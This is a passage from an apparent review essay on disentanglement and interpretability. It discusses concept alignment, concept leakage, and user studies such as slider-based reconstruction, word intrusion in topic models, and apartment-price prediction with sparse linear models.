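Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses need different degrees of identifiability. A linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear mixing of the factors. Steering a model's behaviour may require only the right group of factors, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires individual ones. They also argue that identifiability helps to predict when a useful feature will stop working, because it specifies the assumptions that have to hold. This helps only if someone can check those assumptions, which is often difficult for the theorems about sparse dependence.

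### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato and colleagues define interpretability by whether a machine and a particular person can communicate. A doctor may need an explanation to use the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to the patient. The definition must therefore include the person's vocabulary as well as the true factors and the machine's variables.

Their central idea is name transfer. Imagine that a person has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as colour and shape, and can watch the machine's variables while turning it. If turning the colour knob moves one variable in a predictable way, the person can call that variable "colour". Formally, machine variable mⱼ is aligned with the person's concepts h if

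mⱼ = μⱼ(h_π(j), nⱼ)

where π(j) selects a single concept for each machine variable and nⱼ is independent noise. Two requirements apply:

- As long as the selected concept stays fixed, mⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes all the others. Every concept also has at least one variable.
- As the selected concept increases, the average value of mⱼ always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement if one treats the person's concepts as the true factors. The second requirement makes alignment stronger than disentanglement. For example, a variable could depend only on brightness but have the values 2, 3 and 1 for dark, medium and bright pictures. It would be disentangled, but someone who saw it rise from 1 to 2 would have trouble guessing that the picture had gone from bright to dark.

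For smooth factors that vary over an interval, element-wise recovery already satisfies both requirements with respect to the *true* factors. But it can't guarantee that a person thinks in terms of those factors, even with sparser connections. This is the main gap between the identifiability theorems and interpretability.

Alignment also permits some mixing that element-wise recovery forbids. For example, a model may describe an object's position by distance and angle, and a person can still treat the two numbers together as "position". Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such blocks, as long as the concepts in a block belong together and the person can anticipate how the block will change. They think a block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to use. They leave the psychological question of which blocks are simple enough to user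 studies.

People also expect concepts to affect one another in certain ways. Someone who heats a piece of metal expects its colour to change, and would hesitate to call a variable "temperature" if raising it never affected the variable for colour. A model with independent sliders could violate these expectations even if each slider matched a familiar concept.

The paper does not claim that alignment is strictly sufficient or necessary for interpretability. People can misread an explanation made of aligned concepts because they are inattentive or overloaded. They can also understand an explanation when alignment is only approximate, or when it holds only for the concepts in the explanations they see. The paper reports no experiments with people, so it offers a precise hypothesis about interpretability rather than evidence that alignment produces it.

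Testing alignment requires labels for a person's concepts, ideally from the person who will use the model, because labels from a public data set may have familiar names but different meanings. Unsupervised methods, including those based on sparsity, were supposed to avoid the practical burden of collecting labels.

### Concept leakage

A variable can match its label well and still carry information about something else, a problem known as concept leakage. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a model learns the shape and size of a white figure from labelled images in which the figure is always in the centre. The test images show the figure near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a classifier predicts which corner is closer using only the learned shape and size variables. Shape and size should be useless for this, so if the classifier does better than chance, the variables must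 also carry information about position.

Leakage can make an explanation misleading. A person who reads that a decision depended only on shape and size would reasonably conclude that position had no influence, even if the shape and size factors also carried information about position that affected the decision.

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the best possible classifier using the two variables improves average log-likelihood over a classifier that uses only the frequency of each label. They prove that leakage is zero if the variables contain no information about the irrelevant factors, so aligned variables don't leak.

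They also state the converse, that zero leakage means the variables contain no such information, but this reverses the inequality they rely on. For example, if the figure can be anywhere in a square and the shape variable reveals only how far it lies towards the top-left, the variable does not help to tell top-right from bottom-left. The measured leakage is then zero even though the variable contains information about position. A convincing test for leakage would need several labels.

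Partial recovery can be thought of as leakage, where a learned factor picks up part of another true factor. When a learned factor equals its true factor plus half of another independent one, the mean correlation coefficient may look good at 0.89, even though the learned factor also accounts for a fifth of the other factor's variance. Someone who named the learned factor after its main component would be wrong about part of what it does.

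### What makes a factor "true"

Outside simulations, nobody can compare learned factors with the true ones, and there may be no single correct list of factors. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat "true" factors as formal reference variables that specify which distinctions someone could recover from the available evidence, including natural variation, experiments and assumptions. These factors need not exist separately in the world.

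If one of two iron filings is magnetised, looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text always changes together with its topic, no analysis of those texts can separate the two. Evidence in which one changes without the other would make it possible to tell them apart.

In the timed quiz, for example, the scores alone can't distinguish speed and care from competence and caution. If an experimenter put people under time pressure and only their speed changed, both competence and caution would shift in the alternative description. That would be a reason to prefer speed and care.

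On this reading, sparse dependence is a criterion for choosing which factors are of interest, rather than a discovery about hidden causes. This is a sensible description of the methods when the true factors are unknown. But it also makes their success easier to overstate, because the sparsest factors are correct by definition unless other evidence counts against them. Nobody may find the factors that satisfy the criterion useful.

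### Matching images with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use a model's factors. Each question shows two images that the decoder produced from different factor values. The participant adjusts the first image, using a slider for each continuous factor and buttons for each categorical one, until it is close enough to the second. Participants who understand the factors should be able to do this quickly. Anyone who can't finish may move on after 30 or 45 seconds of trying.

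The team used three data sets: dSprites, handwritten digits, and Sinelines, a set of curves with 64 points each. Every curve is the sum of a line and a wave,

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

so the five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. For dSprites and Sinelines, the team compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder built on the true factors. For digits, where the true factors are unknown, they compared five learned models. One was the β-TCVAE, which encourages independent factors. Another was a semi-supervised version of it that also learned from digit labels. The last was InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network that tries to separate digit from style without labels.

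The main studies recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The first two data sets had 90 participants, 30 of whom did the slider task, and digits had 105. The team also interviewed 13 students while they worked. The table shows average results for models with five factors, and a difficulty of 7 is the hardest rating.

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Questions completed | Difficulty |
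|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | | 62% | 5.0 |
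| Digits | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | | 73% | 3.4 |

On the first two data sets, people did better with more disentangled models. This is good evidence that disentanglement can help people, at least when the true factors are familiar, such as size and position. The designers of these data sets chose factors that people understand, so the result may not carry over to factors such as unknown biological processes.

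The evidence on digits is weaker. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data also improve interpretability on real data. But the most successful model was trained with digit labels, so its advantage may come mostly from supervision. The β-TCVAE, which used no labels, led the ordinary autoencoder in completion, but the reported means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.01 for that difference. This is well above 0.00011, the threshold after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests.

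For digits, the team also excluded anyone who failed every question. With ten factors, 88% of participants using the semi-supervised model passed this filter, compared with 42% of those using the autoencoder. Those who passed completed 71% of the questions with the semi-supervised model and 35% with the autoencoder. The true gap was probably larger, because the filter excluded a larger share of the autoencoder group.

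None of these models penalises dependence, so the study does not test whether sparse connections help. It shows that people can use factors with dense connections. In Sinelines, each of the five factors affects essentially every point on the curve, yet participants given the true factors completed 83% of the questions, the highest rate in the study. The rules behind the factors are simple, and people could learn them by moving the sliders.

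In the VAE for dSprites, two factors mixed horizontal and vertical position, so each moved the shape diagonally. One interview participant worked this out but found the relationship, which was also nonlinear, confusing and had to experiment more. Diagonal axes describe position as completely as horizontal and vertical ones, so the difficulty seems to come from a mismatch with the participant's own concepts.

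The students could also type a label for each digit factor. They called the categorical factor in the five-factor semi-supervised model "number", "digit" or "class". Their labels for one of the β-TCVAE's factors included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1", which shows that people can find a factor nameable but disagree about what it is.

The team compared the slider task with a more conventional one, in which participants saw pictures of one factor changing and judged whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. This task did not clearly distinguish between the models. On Sinelines, participants who saw example images answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The students interviewed mostly matched pictures by eye without trying to understand the factors.

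This is a reason for caution about much of the earlier image evidence for sparse dependence, in which researchers changed one factor at a time and looked at the results. Such images can be easy to read without showing whether people could use the factors together.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Topic models allow a test that needs neither true factors nor sliders. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced this test, called word intrusion. A participant sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tries to pick out the intruder. If the topic makes sense, the intruder should be obvious, like "apple" among five animals. Random guessing would find it one time in six.

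They fitted three topic models to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight people on Mechanical Turk answered each question. In one topic about politics, seven of the eight chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model ranked it among the topic's main words.

The correlated topic model usually predicted held-out text best, but people found its intruders least often. Across the models, better prediction tended to go with lower human scores. The test itself may partly explain this, since an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. Still, the result means that the sparse VAE's better predictions of held-out text are not evidence that its factors are easier to understand.

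Chang and colleagues did not vary the sparsity of connections, and word intrusion would be a poor way to study it. Participants see only a topic's top five words and the intruder, so they would give the same answers however many other words the topic affected. But the test could have replaced the informal reading of the sparse VAE's word lists. Participants might have struggled to pick out an intruder mixed in with "given", "network", "method", "bayesian" and "neural".

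### Models with few inputs

The most direct evidence on the number of connections comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs, with its formula either shown or hidden. The models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so only the presentation of the model differed.

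In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who saw the two-input formula did best, and those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with another 598 people and lower prices, showed the same pattern. Showing people how a model works seems to have helped them predict its answers only when there were few connections to follow.

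This experiment supports one part of the case for sparse dependence, that people can more easily predict the output of a model with few connections. It doesn't test the other part, that people can more easily name the factors, because the inputs were already familiar quantities such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. It also varied how many inputs affect one output, not how many observed variables each factor affects.

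Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. People with the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than those with the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. The models also added $350,000 per bathroom and so seriously overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula were worse at correcting this mistake, staying closer to the bad prediction than those who could not.

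Information overload may explain this. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when the screen displayed a notice that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that designers should test interpretable models on users instead of trusting their own intuitions.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports a similar limit. When people had to choose the more accurate of two models, the number of inputs in the explanation had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). Fewer connections may therefore help people predict what a model will do without helping them judge how accurate it is.

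### Experiments closer to sparse dependence

Several studies have used word intrusion on word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) and *SPINE* (2017) compared dense vectors with sparse ones, in which few dimensions are active for any one word. Both studies therefore test a sparse code.

A method by Park and colleagues comes closer. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), it uses factor analysis to rotate word vectors until each row or column of the table of vectors has only a few large values, and Park and colleagues used word intrusion to test the new dimensions on people. Since a rotation loses no information, a change in people's scores would have to come from the choice of axes. But the rotation produces a sparse code if words are treated as the examples, and sparse loadings if they are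 treated as the observed variables.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), three annotators could usually say what a high value of a component meant but not a low one, or the reverse. This complicates naming a factor.

Another approach is to let people define the factors themselves. With *GANravel* (2023), users adjust the directions in which an image generator changes its pictures until each direction does what they want. The participants separated the directions in all the tasks. This approach addresses alignment directly, without a sparsity condition, but it takes each user's time and works only for effects that people can see.

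A brief search found no newer user study that isolates sparse dependence. An experiment could use Ross and colleagues' slider task with two versions of the same decoder, one with its factors rotated. Both versions could produce exactly the same images, so neither would have easier targets. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of recovery, the data would have to resemble the timed quiz, where the sparsest factors are mixtures of the true ones. If people did better with the mixtures, the benefit would come from the sparse connections or from a closer match with their own concepts, not from recovering the true factors.
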